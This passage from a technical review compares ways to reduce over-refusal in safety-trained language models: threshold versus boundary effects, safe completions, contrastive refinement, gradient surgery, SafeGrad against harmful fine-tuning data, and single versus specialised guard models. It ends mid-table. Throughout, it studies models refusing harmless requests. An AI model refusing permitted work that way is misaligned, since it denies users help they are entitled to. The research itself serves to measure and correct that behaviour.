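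That example may reflect a conflict between two safety goals within the policy itself. Advice on safer injection can protect someone who will take the drug anyway, but it also helps with illegal drug use. Anthropic says that its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use. Training separately for each harm wouldn't settle how to answer such a request, because someone would still have to decide which goal comes first.

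The same model's results on suicide and self-harm are only weak evidence of interference. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, had got worse in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said it was working on the problem in training for later models. In September, 60% of this model's conversations on the topic were appropriate, up from 54% for Mythos 5, while the score for illegal drugs had fallen. Work on self-harm may have weakened protection against drugs, but the margin of error on each self-harm figure is 14 percentage points, so the model may not have improved on self-harm.

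### A stricter threshold or a worse boundary

A model that begins to refuse more harmless requests may have become more cautious or worse at recognising harm, and the two problems need different remedies. Suppose a model gives every request a harm score and refuses those above a threshold. The invented figures below are for 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them.

| Threshold | Model A: harmful answered | Model A: harmless refused | Model B: harmful answered | Model B: harmless refused |
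|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Medium | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Strict | 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Moving Model A from the medium threshold to the strict one makes it answer fewer harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones. This is a threshold shift, and moving the threshold back undoes it. Model B has a worse boundary, so no choice of threshold would make it as good as Model A. At its strict setting, Model B answers 10 harmful requests and refuses 30 harmless ones, whereas Model A refuses only 10 harmless requests when it answers the same number of harmful ones.

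A test with only harmless requests can't distinguish these cases, because refusals rise from 10 to 20 whether Model A becomes strict or Model B replaces Model A at the medium threshold. The cases differ on the harmful requests, where the strict Model A answers 5 and Model B answers 20.

With several harm categories, a threshold problem can look like a boundary problem. Suppose that the figures for Model A apply to both fraud and privacy, but training has left the model lenient on fraud and strict on privacy. On average across the two categories, it answers 12.5% of harmful requests and refuses 12.5% of harmless ones. Both rates would be 10% with medium thresholds. The model's ability to recognise fraud and privacy violations hasn't changed, so adjusting the two thresholds would fix the problem. Tests for interference should therefore measure both error rates separately for each category,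 at several levels of strictness.

Chat models have no explicit threshold, but developers can make them stricter. Steering along a refusal direction, as described earlier, increases refusals of every kind. A system prompt can have a similar effect. On Anthropic's consumer app, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests instead of 94.67%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Both changes are consistent with a stricter threshold. However, Anthropic's harmless requests are so easy for the model that we can infer little from them about how it treats difficult ones.

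The threshold is easier to see in a separate classifier. Anthropic set the classifiers around Fable 5 to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this safety margin much larger than at any earlier launch. It later revised the biology rules to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. The new version blocked far fewer harmless requests and still generally caught harmful ones. It seems to separate the two better, although some of the improvement may come from changing what the rules allow.

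### Safe completions

Training a model to choose between full compliance and refusal can make its behaviour depend heavily on wording. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused when a request for the same information began by asking how to light it.

Their alternative, safe completions, focuses on the safety of the reply instead of the request. The model can answer in full, give general information without practical details, or decline and suggest something else. They compared the two versions of the model mentioned earlier, one trained with refusals and one with safe completions, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The prompts fell into four harm categories: illicit behaviour (67%), hate (14%), sensitive information (10%) and erotic content (9%).

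Safety improved most on ambiguous requests about illicit behaviour and malicious requests about hate. Dividing each category by the user's intent also showed one small decline, on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

Human reviewers also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. Changing the threshold for refusal would normally improve either safety or helpfulness and worsen the other, so the gains in both are good evidence of a real improvement.

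A model can become more helpful by adding a useful alternative to a refusal, without getting any better at deciding which requests are harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, for instance, the two models were about equally safe, but the one trained to give safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Safe completions also reduce the need for a sharp boundary between harmful and harmless requests, since a model that is unsure about a request can give a general answer.

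### Contrastive refinement

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) works more directly on the boundary between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. Before ordinary safety training, its method uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 lookalikes to change the activations in a middle layer of the model, pushing the two groups apart and drawing prompts within each group together. This is meant to reduce the effect of later refusal training on the harmless lookalikes.

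The table compares this with standard safety training and with SCANS, a method that adjusts refusal by steering activations. The first number in each cell is the percentage of prompts the model answered in OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful. The second is the percentage of 938 harmful prompts it handled safely.

| Model | Standard training | SCANS | Contrastive refinement |
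|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 / 72 | 87 / 65 | 83 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 / 95 | 50 / 94 | 71 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 / 93 | 86 / 88 | 85 / 91 |

On the smallest model, SCANS answered more harmless prompts but handled harmful ones less safely, as would happen with a more lenient refusal threshold. Contrastive refinement improved both results on that model, so a change in threshold can't fully explain its effect. On the two larger models, contrastive refinement greatly reduced over-refusal but lowered the safety score by one or two points. It probably also improved the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts in those models, but confirming this would require results at several levels of strictness.

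The researchers came close to that for Qwen2.5-1.5B by testing it repeatedly during safety training. With standard training, the model answered far fewer harmless prompts as it became safer, whereas with contrastive refinement it kept answering most of them. Those prompts came from XSTest, which the contrastive stage had also used, so the comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. General ability also declined somewhat, with Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, falling from 0.45 to 0.39.

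The method treats all harmful prompts as one group, so it draws fraud and self-harm prompts closer together and pushes both away from harmless requests. This might help protection spread from one category to another, but it might also make it harder for a model to learn the different replies that the two categories need.

### Competing rewards

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) worked with a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for considering harmful ideas in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. They hoped that exploring the harmful interpretation of a request would help the model tell whether that interpretation was right.

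In Kim and Kumar's first attempts, the objectives interfered within one model. When they added the two rewards together and applied the sum to the whole response, the model soon learned to answer safely, but its reasoning kept becoming more harmful. The effect spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. They solved the problem by applying one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer.

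The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for a model trained from the same starting point with a reward for the final answer alone. However, a shift in the refusal threshold alone could raise this score, because it is the quadratic mean of the two rates, √((s² + c²)/2), which favours unequal values. For example, a model with 0.892 on both measures would score 0.892, but if it became stricter and moved to 1.000 for safety and 0.854 for answering harmless prompts, it would score 0.930.

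Other results make it more likely that safety training helps models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Kim and Kumar report that SEAR had the lowest over-refusal among the models they compared. It also gave safer answers than the baseline when an attacker wrote the beginning of its reasoning, scoring 0.901 on one set of harmful prompts against the baseline's 0.869. OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

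None of the three training experiments varied the number of harm categories. Yuan and colleagues trained both models on the same categories, and contrastive refinement merged all harmful prompts into one group. Kim and Kumar's safety reward used a classifier that scored each answer in every category, but counted only the highest score. These experiments therefore could not have detected whether adding a category makes the boundaries of the existing ones less precise.

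## What does gradient surgery do, and does it beat weighting the losses?

If two harm categories conflict, a developer can use gradient surgery or loss weighting. Gradient surgery alters each objective's gradient before combining them, so that a step for one objective does less damage to another. Loss weighting, which the literature calls scalarization, trains on a fixed weighted sum of the losses. In comparisons from 2022, well-tuned ordinary training did as well as surgery. Recent results on language models are more favorable to surgery, but the main ones don't show whether tuned loss weights would have done as well. No one seems to have published a test of surgery between harm categories.

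### The projection step

The best-known method is PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, from Yu and colleagues. At each training step it starts with one gradient per objective and takes the dot product of each pair. If the dot product is zero or positive, both gradients stay as they are. If it is negative, PCGrad projects each gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂,

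and likewise for g₂′ with the indices swapped. It then adds up the results and takes a step against the sum.

In the toy model from earlier, the fraud gradient is g₁ = (1, 0) and the self-harm gradient is g₂ = (−1.8, 2.4). Their dot product is −1.8 and |g₂|² is 9, so

g₁′ = (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−1.8, 2.4) = (0.64, 0.48),
g₂′ = (−1.8, 2.4) + 1.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 2.4).

The sum is (0.64, 2.88). With a step size of 0.1, the fraud loss falls by 0.064, whereas ordinary training raised it by 0.08. The self-harm loss falls by 0.576 instead of 0.72. The total loss falls by 0.64 either way, so in this example surgery only changes how the improvement is divided between the two goals.

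With two objectives, a small enough step of this kind lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. g₂′ is perpendicular to g₁, so it has no first-order effect on the fraud loss. With more objectives, this isn't guaranteed, because PCGrad projects each gradient off every other one it conflicts with, in random order, and a later projection can undo an earlier one. For example, if three gradients are equally long and 120 degrees apart, projecting the first off the second and then off the third leaves it in conflict with the second again.

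### Surgery is a kind of reweighting

Projecting g₁ off g₂ just adds some multiple of g₂ to it. For two conflicting gradients with cosine c, the PCGrad sum is therefore a weighted sum of the original gradients:

g₁′ + g₂′ = (1 + |c|·|g₂|/|g₁|) g₁ + (1 + |c|·|g₁|/|g₂|) g₂.

In the toy model, the weights are 2.8 for fraud and 1.2 for self-harm, and a developer who had chosen them in advance would have taken the same step as PCGrad. Any fraud weight between 1.8 and 5 times the self-harm weight would have lowered both losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the losses at each step, with partly random factors if there are more than two losses.

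The shorter gradient gets the larger weight. If both gradients are equally long, both weights are 1 + |c|, and the projected sum points in the same direction as the plain sum. With g₂ shortened to (−0.6, 0.8), the plain sum is (0.4, 0.8) and the projected sum is (0.64, 1.28), which is 1.6 times as long. Optimisers such as Adam adjust for the overall size of the gradients, so they would largely cancel a constant factor like this. So when two objectives have equally long gradients, PCGrad does little more than change the step size, however badly the objectives conflict.

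### When PCGrad should help

This fits Yu and colleagues' three conditions for harm: conflicting gradients, unequal gradient lengths and high curvature. If the loss surface curves sharply upwards, a step helps the objective with the longer gradient less than the slope at the starting point suggests, and harms the other more. In their two-parameter example with two steep, curved valleys, Adam stalled where all three conditions held.

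They also prove that one PCGrad step gives a total loss at least as low as an ordinary step under certain conditions. The first is that the cosine is no higher than −Φ, where

Φ = 2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²).

Φ is 1 for equally long gradients and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. The other two conditions require high curvature along the step and a large step size. The toy model only just meets the first condition, since its cosine is −0.6 and Φ is 0.6. It can't meet the curvature condition, because the curvature along the step would have to be 1.36 times the maximum the theorem allows anywhere. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about the total loss in this example, although surgery does stop the fraud loss from rising.

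The convergence guarantee is also limited. For two convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad ends up either at the lowest total loss or at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. In the second case, both projections are zero, so training stops even if an ordinary step would still lower the total loss, as it would with gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 0). Yu and colleagues reply that exact opposition is unlikely because gradients from random batches are noisy.

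The two theorems never apply at the same time. If L is the maximum curvature, the convergence result requires a step size of at most 1/L, while the result that a single PCGrad step can beat an ordinary gradient step requires at least 2/L. The case for PCGrad therefore depends mostly on experiments.

### MGDA, CAGrad and Gradient Vaccine

Other methods choose each update by solving a small optimisation problem based on Pareto optimality. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other setting of its parameters lowers one loss without raising another. Usually many models meet this condition, each with a different trade-off, and together they form the Pareto front.

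MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

minimise |w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K|², with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights adding up to 1.

A small step against the shortest average lowers every loss, unless that average is zero. In that case no small step lowers them all to first order, and MGDA stops. The shortest average is never longer than the shortest single gradient, which could be a serious drawback for safety training. If a model already refuses nearly every request about violence, so that the violence gradient is close to zero, MGDA would almost stop the model from learning about fraud too. Implementations often rescale the gradients first, which changes this behaviour.

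CAGrad, or conflict-averse gradient descent, stays closer to ordinary training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, start from the average gradient g₀ and look nearby for the update d that does most for the worst-off objective:

maximise the smallest of g₁·d, …, g_K·d, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|.

Here c is a number the developer chooses, not the cosine. With c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows very large, its update direction approaches MGDA's. For c below 1, Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at other points on the Pareto front, and the developer can't directly control which.

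The table shows each method applied to the toy model with a step size of 0.1. It uses averages to make the steps comparable, so the changes for ordinary training and PCGrad are half those given above.

| Method | Weight on fraud | Weight on self-harm | Change in fraud loss | Change in self-harm loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.040 | −0.360 |
| PCGrad | 1.40 | 0.60 | −0.032 | −0.288 |
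| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.50 | −0.023 | −0.246 |
| MGDA | 0.79 | 0.21 | −0.042 | −0.042 |

All three methods put more weight on fraud. MGDA improves both losses equally but gives up most of the progress on self-harm. With CAGrad, the fraud loss would still rise if c were below about 0.32.

Gradient Vaccine, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021 for multilingual models, generalises PCGrad's projection. PCGrad raises a negative cosine between two gradients to zero, whereas Gradient Vaccine can use any target cosine. With a target of 0.3, it could pull two gradients closer together even if they didn't conflict.

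### The cost of separate gradients

Ordinary training adds up the losses and computes the gradient of the total in one backward pass. Gradient surgery needs a separate gradient for each objective, which normally means one backward pass each. With the 12 categories in AILuminate, that makes 12 passes and 66 pairs of gradients to compare at every step. For a model with eight billion parameters, one gradient takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing all 12 would take about 192 gigabytes.

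How much gradient surgery slows training varies a lot. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than ordinary training on a face-recognition dataset with 40 tasks, but only 30% slower on a street-scene dataset with far fewer tasks. For language models, *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) puts the computation usually needed for surgery at two to three times that of ordinary training. It proposes avoiding surgery by choosing examples with compatible gradients before training.

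To reduce computation, Liu and colleagues compute separate gradients for only a sample of the tasks at each step. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, apply surgery to one block of parameters at a time, so they never store a complete gradient for each objective. For a model with eight billion parameters, their method used 61.3 gigabytes of memory per GPU, compared with 60.5 for ordinary fine-tuning and 85.9 for surgery on the whole model at once. Each GPU handled a different objective, so the backward passes ran in parallel, but the GPUs still had to exchange their gradients, and that traffic grows with the number of objectives. Memory is no longer much of an obstacle, but dozens of harm categories would still require a lot of computation and communication between GPUs.

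### The case for ordinary training

To test whether surgery is worthwhile, Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several related methods with the unweighted sum of the losses. They gave every method standard regularisation where it helped, such as weight decay and early stopping, to keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely. No method consistently beat the unweighted sum on three image datasets or two sets of simulated robot tasks.

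The robot tasks are particularly relevant because Yu and colleagues had reported that PCGrad improved multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points. Kurin and colleagues made ordinary training more stable, partly by normalising the rewards, and PCGrad's advantage disappeared on a set of 10 tasks. On a set of 50, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An ordinary run on those 50 tasks took about 15 hours, while a PCGrad run took more than a week.

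They suggest that surgery often helps by acting as a regulariser. Without explicit regularisation, the surgery methods overfitted later than ordinary training did, an effect similar to adding weight decay. MGDA and PCGrad can also stop before the total loss reaches its minimum, which limits overfitting as early stopping does. If they are right, a benefit from surgery doesn't show that gradient conflict was the problem.

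Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested loss weighting more directly. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which on average has the same effect as weighting the losses. The resulting models formed a trade-off curve between the two languages. PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all produced models on that curve, so some fixed weighting could match each of them. The weights these methods implied also barely changed during most training runs.

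Gradient surgery did worse than fixed weights when one language had much less training data. Xin and colleagues had about 41 million training examples for French and 0.6 million for Romanian. A fixed split of about 30% to 70% produced the models that did best on both languages. The special methods, including surgery, ended up with nearly equal weights and did clearly worse on new sentences. Harm categories are often just as unbalanced, so a method that sets weights automatically could easily give bad ones to a small category such as self-harm.

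When Xin and colleagues simulated tuning with only three learning rates, the choice of those three affected the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did, so a small improvement from a new method may only mean that the baseline was tuned less. The extra compute may also be better used on a larger model. Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. A deeper model with ordinary training was about as slow, and it improved the trade-off at every weighting.

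### Trade-offs that weighting cannot reach

In theory, loss weighting has a weakness that some surgery methods avoid. Suppose a developer could train only three models, with these losses:

| Model | Fraud loss | Self-harm loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

Model C is Pareto-optimal, since neither of the others is at least as good on both harms. But minimising a weighted sum of the losses always selects one of the two lopsided models, A or B. If the weights add up to 1, C's weighted sum is always 6, while the lower of A's and B's is never above 5.

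Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen in the linear networks described earlier. If the shared layer is wide enough, any choice of weights works. If it is narrower than the number of tasks, the achievable losses form several curved surfaces, and a balanced model can lie in a valley where they meet, which no weighting reaches. In this narrower case, weighting finds every optimal trade-off only under strict conditions on how the tasks relate. For randomly chosen tasks, those conditions become very unlikely as the number of tasks grows.

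They also tested this on data from a robot arm, using three prediction tasks and a shared layer one unit wide. The models trained with 100,000 random weightings tended to perform well on only one or two tasks. MGDA found a more balanced model that none of the weightings had produced.

The proof covers only linear networks with shared inputs whose width is either one unit or one fewer than the number of tasks. Hu and colleagues argue that the usual theory, which assumes convex losses, can't explain why weighting works so well in real networks. They don't dispute Xin and colleagues' experiments. A language model with billions of parameters, trained on a few thousand refusals, probably has enough capacity to fit all of them. If so, the limitation they prove may not matter much for its training loss, though we can infer little from the theory about how the model treats new requests.

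Hu and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by choosing at random between two trained models. Choosing between A and B with equal probability gives an average loss of 5 on each harm, lower than C's loss on both. This would work poorly for refusals, because someone who wants help with fraud could keep asking until the model that is weak on fraud replied.

### Recent tests on language models

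The networks in these older comparisons were tiny by current standards. Xin and colleagues' largest translation model had 187 million parameters. Hoang and colleagues used models with four to eight billion parameters and treated eight languages as the competing objectives. They fine-tuned each model on 1,630 conversations and reasoning problems, translated into every language. The table shows average scores on tests of reading, science, mathematics and general knowledge across the eight languages. "Balanced batches" means ordinary training with equal amounts of each language in every batch.

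| Model | Before | Ordinary | Balanced batches | PCGrad | CAGrad | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 69.3 |

All three methods beat balanced batches on all four models, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. This is the best evidence so far that gradient surgery can help when fine-tuning language models. But balanced batches are only one choice of weights, and the main comparison doesn't include a search for better ones, which would be needed to answer Xin and colleagues' criticism.

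Surgery seems to do more than remove conflict. Gradients for different languages conflicted often and severely in Llama-3-8B but mostly agreed in Qwen3-8B. Yet the best surgery method beat balanced batches by similar margins, 1.6 points in Llama-3-8B and 1.4 in Qwen3-8B. Surgery also improved scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points in five languages that were not in the training data. Much of the benefit seems to come from the model forgetting less. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's reading score from 59.1 to 53.1, while with CAGrad it fell only to 57.2. These results would also fit Kurin and colleagues' idea that surgery acts as a regulariser.

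In the test closest to safety training, Chen and colleagues used gradient surgery to reduce over-refusal. Their method, GOAL, first finds the ten directions that hold most of the energy in the gradients of refusals to harmful prompts. During training, it removes those directions from the gradients of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and are paired with helpful answers. It doesn't change the gradients from harmful prompts. GOAL also adds a contrastive loss that pushes the model's representations of the two kinds of prompts apart.

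Chen and colleagues tested the projection separately, with the same 500 training examples. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless lookalikes from OR-Bench that the model answered, followed by its safety score on four sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projection only | Projection and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 58 / 97.7 | 66 / 98.5 | 70 / 98.8 |
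| Llama-2-7B | 66 / 97.9 | 72 / 98.1 | 77 / 98.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59 / 99.8 | 70 / 98.8 | 73 / 99.8 |

In the first two models, projection improved both numbers, so it probably did more than make the models less strict. In Llama-2-13B, it lowered safety by one point. Most of the improvement still came from training on correctly labelled lookalikes. For harmless lookalikes, Chen and colleagues measured the log probability each model gave a refusal minus the log probability it gave a helpful answer. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning lowered this difference from 0.187 to −0.086, and projection lowered it further to −0.141. The other two models showed the same pattern.

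They also checked whether AdamW's rescaling of each parameter's update turned the projected gradient back towards the directions that surgery removed, which can happen with all these methods. The effect was small here, with about 4% of the rescaled gradient's length in those directions.

Chen and colleagues considered giving harmful prompts less weight instead, but argued that this would weaken the training signal for real refusals. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) offers a compromise between fixed weights and surgery, in a method for fine-tuning guard models. Every 20 steps, it measures the cosine s between the task gradient and the safety gradient, then adjusts the weight λ on the safety loss. Within the limits set for λ, the full update simplifies to

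λ ← λ(1 − 0.025s).

Conflict therefore slowly raises the weight on safety, and agreement slowly lowers it. With a steady cosine of −0.1, the weight would rise by only about 13% in 1,000 steps.

Gradient length is a poor guide to which objectives need more training. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) tested sampling tasks with longer gradients more often. The more strongly the sampling favoured those tasks, the worse the models did on average. This supports Yu and colleagues' concern that long gradients dominate, though a developer can also address this by changing the loss weights.

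### SafeGrad

The most direct use of gradient surgery for safety is *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A few harmful examples in a customer's data can undo a model's refusal training. At each step, SafeGrad computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a small set of trusted safety examples. If they conflict, it projects the customer's gradient to remove the component that opposes the safety gradient, and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. PCGrad would project both. *NeuronGuard* chooses at random which of the two to project, so that it doesn't always change the same objective's gradient.

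SafeGrad's safety loss is unusual too. Instead of training on fixed refusals, it compares the model with a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. For each next word in a reply to a harmful prompt, it computes the KL divergence

Σ P₀(word) · log(P₀(word) / P(word)),

where P₀ is the frozen copy's probability and P is the current model's. The sum is zero if the two agree and grows as they diverge. This teaches the model to keep all the probabilities it had before, not just to repeat one particular refusal.

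In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They used 1,000 customer examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful, and 100 safety examples. They then gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts and measured the percentage of replies that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe replies, 5% harmful data | Unsafe replies, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
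|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| SafeInstr (mixes in safety examples) | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| Lisa (alternates between the two datasets) | 13.1 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| BESA (trains a secret safety trigger) | 5.0 | 22.5 | 93.6 |
| PTST (adds a safety prompt after training) | 3.7 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad was the only method that kept the model safe as the share of harmful data rose, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. It also had the lowest average rate of unsafe replies on Llama-3-8B (2.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.8%).

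It is less clear how much of this is due to surgery. The KL loss matters a great deal. With ten safety examples, SafeGrad gave 4.6% unsafe replies with the KL loss and 31.5% with an ordinary refusal loss, with projection in both cases. With 100 examples and 20% harmful data, SafeGrad with the ordinary loss gave 11.7% unsafe replies, compared with 32.7% for SafeInstr. That gap could come from projection, but also from how the two methods weight safety. Safety examples make up about 9% of SafeInstr's data, whereas SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step and gives it full weight.

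Projection itself changes the weight on safety. If c is the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient, and ρ is the weight on safety, SafeGrad's update under conflict equals

g_user + (ρ + |c|·|g_user|/|g_safety|) g_safety.

With 25% harmful data, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 between the two gradients. If the gradients were equally long, projection would raise the weight on safety from 1 to 1.05. If the safety gradient were a hundredth as long, projection would raise it to 6. The KL loss starts at zero because the model starts out identical to its frozen copy, so the safety gradient may well stay short for much of training. Surgery could then have a much larger effect than we would expect from the small cosine.

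Yi and colleagues tried safety weights from 0.5 to 100 with projection, but their comparisons don't include the KL loss without projection. Until someone tests that at various fixed weights, a fixed weight of perhaps 5 or 10 remains a plausible alternative. SafeGrad also needs more compute. By Yi and colleagues' measure, which multiplies GPU memory by time, it used nearly four times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, or about twice as much with the ordinary refusal loss.

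### Surgery between harm categories

SafeGrad protects safety as a whole from a customer's data, but it doesn't reconcile one harm with another. It could even hide a loss of protection in one category, because its safety gradient averages over all the safety examples. Suppose the fraud gradient is (1, 1), the self-harm gradient is (1, −1), and the customer's gradient is (0, −2). The average safety gradient is (1, 0). Its dot product with the customer's gradient is zero, so SafeGrad detects no conflict and the update uses their sum, (1, −2). This update lowers the average safety loss but raises the fraud loss, because the dot product of (1, −2) with the fraud gradient is −1. Yi and colleagues report only the overall rate of unsafe replies, which would not reveal such a shift.

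Applying gradient surgery across harm categories would mean computing a separate gradient for each category and projecting the ones that conflict. This might change little for plainly harmful prompts, because the refusal gradients measured so far mostly don't seem to conflict, and PCGrad changes only gradients that do. It might have more effect if each category's training data also included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

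A fair test would compare PCGrad or CAGrad with the best of several fixed weightings, each with the same amount of tuning. It should also include fixed weights equal to the average weights that surgery uses, to show whether adjusting them at every step adds anything. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) includes such a control for models that both interpret and generate images. Alongside PCGrad and a method that adjusts the weights during training, it tests fixed weights of 0.93 and 0.07, the values the adaptive method settled on.

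Weighting would be the better first step for a category that is weak because it has few examples. The category's gradient may conflict with none of the others and still contribute too little to the total. In that case PCGrad would change nothing, while a larger weight or more frequent sampling would at least give the category more influence on training.

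## Is one guard model for all harms better than one per harm?

A developer can train a separate guard model for each kind of harm instead of reconciling conflicting gradients in one model, since models that share no parameters can't interfere with each other. The two closest comparisons of these designs had opposite results. In one from May 2026, five specialised guards and a router did slightly better than a single guard at naming the kind of harm. In the other, from 2025, a classifier trained on many policies did much better than classifiers trained on one policy each. Both comparisons also varied something else, such as the total size of the system or the amount of training data, so neither settles whether harm categories interfere within one guard.

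### Five experts and a router

Mo and colleagues, who argued that one guard blurs the boundaries between harms, built a system called RouteGuard to avoid the problem. It has five experts, each a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters. One expert covers only agent safety, such as software agents that act without permission, and another covers only non-violent misconduct. The other three cover several categories each:

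- cyberattacks, copyright and leaks of sensitive information
- physical harm, self-harm, mental health crises and the abuse of children or animals
- hate, sexual content, misinformation and controversial politics

The router is also a guard model. It takes a conversation and outputs a list of the domains involved, or an empty list if it classifies the conversation as safe. The expert for each listed domain then outputs the categories violated in that domain, or "none". RouteGuard combines the results and treats the conversation as safe if no expert detects a violation.

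The training data came from GuardZoo, the merged set of 32,460 conversations on which three language models often disagreed. Human annotators settled the disputed cases. About half of the conversations are unsafe, and about 35% of those violate more than one of the 15 categories of harm. Mo and colleagues set aside two of the nine source datasets for a separate test. They used 80% of the remaining conversations for training and 20%, about 5,200, for the main test.

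They measured performance mostly with F1, which combines precision P, the share of a guard's flags that are correct, with recall R, the share of real violations that it flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If there are 100 cases of fraud and a guard flags 80 conversations as fraud, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 15 categories, so child abuse counts as much as hate speech, even though it is much rarer in the data. Micro F1 pools the decisions for all categories, so common categories affect it most. Mo and colleagues computed both scores on unsafe conversations only, so false alarms on harmless conversations don't lower them.

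The table lists RouteGuard and some of the fine-tuned single guards in order of total size. The number in RouteGuard's name is the size of its router alone, and the experts add three billion parameters.

| System | Total parameters | Safe/unsafe accuracy | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 87.41 | 62.65 | 69.83 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 2 billion | 88.11 | 69.37 | 71.20 |
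| RouteGuard-0.6B | 3.6 billion | 86.28 | 67.76 | 70.58 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 4 billion | 89.17 | 69.93 | 71.27 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 7 billion | 89.21 | 70.24 | 71.88 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8 billion | 88.99 | 70.54 | 71.84 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 11 billion | 89.19 | 70.99 | 72.21 |

RouteGuard-8B had the highest macro F1, at 70.99, but the best single guard reached 70.54 with three billion fewer parameters. Among Qwen3Guard-4B and the systems below it in the table, macro F1 rises with total size regardless of design, so extra parameters could account for RouteGuard's whole lead. Size doesn't explain everything, though, since Google's ShieldGemma-9B scored only 69.66. RouteGuard does have the advantage of not using all its parameters on every input, because conversations that the router classifies as safe never reach an expert.

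A lead of 0.45 points in macro F1 could also come from a single category, because with 15 categories, a gain of about 7 points in one would produce it. Child abuse is the only violation in just 70 of GuardZoo's unsafe conversations, so a few test cases could make that much difference. The two designs are practically tied on the basic decision between safe and unsafe.

### What the experts gain

The scores within each domain are better evidence of interference. Each cell in the next table gives the macro F1 of a specialised expert, then that of a single guard of the same size.

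| Domain | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
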